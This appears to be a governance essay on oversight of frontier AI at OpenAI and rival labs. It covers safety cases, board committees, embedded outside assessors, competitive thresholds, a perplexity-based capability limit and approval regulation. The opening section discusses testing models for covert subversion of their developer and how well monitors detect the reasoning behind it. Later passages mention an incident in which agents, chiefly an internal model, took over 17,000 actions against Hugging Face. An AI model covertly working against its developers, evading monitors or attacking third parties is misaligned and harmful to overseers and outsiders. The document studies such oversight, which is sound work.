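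Apollo Research is now testing four claims at OpenAI about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is weak without the one about detection. Suppose there is initially an even chance that a model has attempted subversion once, and the monitors detect nothing. If they catch 90% of attempts, the chance that it made one falls to 9%. If they catch only 30%, the chance is still 41%. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, so the claim about detection has probably become harder to support.

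A developer could also assemble a safety case after seeing the data, from whatever evidence favours release. A trial protocol names the result that would count as failure before anyone has seen the data. To do the same, a safety case would need a dated list of results that would defeat its argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly meets this requirement. It sets performance levels in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

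*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support outside reviewers, and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. At present, a developer can both write its own safety case and decide whether it is convincing.

### Advisory groups and boards

OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject what the company's Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public interest. Google DeepMind has internal councils that approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

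OpenAI's committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can require further safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, under a commitment that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when the company restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that safety and security is the one narrow area in which the nonprofit kept full control, and that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

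The committee can block a release, but its power differs from the FDA's in two ways. A release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The committee's members also depend on the company for most of their information, unless outsiders can examine the models and report to them.

### The embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have usually worked on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. In September, OpenAI issued seven principles for assessors, one of which asks them to allow time for fixes before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

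Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger promise that month, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the main terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
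|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run, using samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |
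| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Transluce can read raw reasoning, many transcripts from past training runs and OpenAI's safety case documents, which is more than outsiders had before. Even so, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether they may see anything more.

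Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on assessors talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to speak with employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Conversations help assessors discover what they have failed to ask about, which formal data requests do poorly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

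OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

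Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because such a model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, so it would see findings about a similar model, but the public and the next company at risk would not.

The terms the assessors have described give them no authority over a release. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, and its terms don't require OpenAI to hold back a new model until the report arrives. A drug trial's data monitoring committee also only makes recommendations, but it makes them while the company can still stop the trial, and a company that ignored a recommendation would have to explain itself to the regulator. The assessors' influence depends on publicity and on the board committee's willingness to act.

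Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations to check safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that access for outside evaluators is becoming a legal obligation, and that the governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, an auditing bill. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the bill and has argued that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

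### Thresholds under competition

A company that writes its own threshold can also lower it. Under the "Marginal risk" provision of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

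The provision was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under that version of the framework. The May 2026 governance framework has no equivalent but does not replace it. It is unclear whether the rewrite OpenAI announced in August will keep the provision. OpenAI does not appear to have used the provision so far.

The condition about overall risk is hard to apply because the result depends on how attackers behave. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail in 4% of hostile attempts and OpenAI's fail in 1%. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that they fail in 3.5%, which is still better than the rival's. If every attacker uses only the model with the weaker safeguards, their success rate stays at 4%. If attackers try both models and the failures are independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds with at least one rises from 5.0% to 7.4%, an increase of almost half.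 A company under commercial pressure would prefer the first assumption and would have little evidence to test it.

OpenAI has better protection against this kind of drift when it measures abilities. Its High threshold in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model does not change the baseline. A fixed limit on the failure rate would similarly keep the standard for safeguards from drifting.

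Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because less careful rivals would carry on. Even if that reason is sincere, acting on it can leave everyone worse off, since each company may be willing to wait only if the others do. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

### The proposal for shared limits

Agreement among the companies could reduce that cost. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's summary, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory should pass each one only after showing that it has adequate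 safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of writing:

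Perplexity = exp( average of −ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the average corresponds to a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, here about 2.08.

The measure has some advantages as a limit because laboratories can calculate it early, before a model has learned to use tools, and it usually improves with the model's general ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an evaluator at METR who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

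Perplexity scores from different companies may not be comparable, however, because models differ in how they divide text into pieces called tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.7, and the second looks considerably more capable. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to use the same text and measure the loss per character.

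Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

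The most serious drawback of a limit on perplexity is that a company could meet it while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity works here like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, and limiting it gives companies a reason to improve everything else about a model. Two models with identical pretraining loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers if one had much more reinforcement learning.

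Agreement on a measure would also leave open the harder questions of where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't answer them. The FDA's 1.3 limit for diabetes drugs worked because the agency could see the trial results and withhold approval.

### The case for approval regulation

Another way to give every developer the same threshold is to require a government licence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this idea as "approval regulation", which combines minimum testing requirements with a licence that depends at least partly on the results.

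The history of the diabetes drugs is a good argument for a licensing authority, because companies ran heart trials large enough to reveal unexpected harms only after the FDA demanded them. A company has little reason to pay for such a trial voluntarily, since a bad result could ruin its product. Small uplift trials are common in AI for a similar reason. A licensing authority could require larger ones, so that a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage for running them. It could also count harm to outsiders in full, which a company has less incentive to do.

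Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define because a model keeps changing after release, and the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new licence. The harms are also much less well understood than the heart attacks in the diabetes trials, which researchers could count and compare with a known rate.

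AI risks can also spread from one person or system to others, so a trial that follows only the users may miss the people harmed. Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, and a licence for the first gives regulators little information about the third's product. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation to help with some of these problems.

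*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes one approval before a very large training run and a second before deployment. Approval only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face. But a regulator approving a training run has no finished model to test and, like researchers before the first human dose, has to rely on earlier evidence and precautions. Forecasts based on pretraining loss might help, since Kaplan considers loss useful for predicting how capable a model will be, but they would not show whether the model will respect restrictions.

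### Do drug regulators stop too many drugs?

Critics of the FDA argue that it blocks too many drugs that would help patients. When an official approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, but patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug rarely find out. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to be too strict.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) test this charge in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* Their Bayesian analysis weights each type of error by its harm, based on US data on the death and disability each disease causes. They then choose the sample size and false-positive rate that minimise the expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best rate is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the customary one-sided rate of 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate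 is between 1.2% and 1.5%.

By this standard, the FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others because it uses one error rate for diseases that do very different amounts of harm. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by applying a single threshold to a model that helps defenders repair urgent software flaws and to one that offers a small improvement in writing. However, the analysis does not support a generally lenient rule for AI. It weighs a drug's harms against those of the disease it treats, and patients bear both, whereas an AI regulator would also have to include losses to people who gain nothing from the model.

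Regulators and developers have roughly opposite incentives. An agency suffers most from a false go that becomes public, while a company loses revenue with every week of a false stop. This is a reason to separate the two decisions and to require the regulator to publish how much harm it assumes each kind of error would cause, so that others can see when it has become too cautious.

### The law in December 2026

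No US law requires a developer to obtain approval before it releases a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote a governance framework partly to comply with the act, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company's Preparedness Framework applies the term only to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the first definition but not the second. So legislators have widened the range of harms the company must address, even without a power to refuse a release.

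The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the Code of Practice, but it does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can later require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under a power that was due to take effect in August 2026. A recall would come too late if the model's weights had already been published.

In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments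 as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a release |
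|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, Code voluntary | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's transparency act | In force | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Government can block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
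| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government can block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval because it would hold a model back when the evidence is unclear. The developer would need approval before release, which would require good enough evidence of safety. If the government only had the power to block releases, a model would go out unless officials found enough evidence of danger in time. Because the Act presumes a model unsafe, it would allow fewer false gos but cause more false stops.

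The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving them a legal basis that OpenAI's present assessors lack. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so they would bear more of the cost of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements and expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, with obligations limited to the few frontier laboratories.
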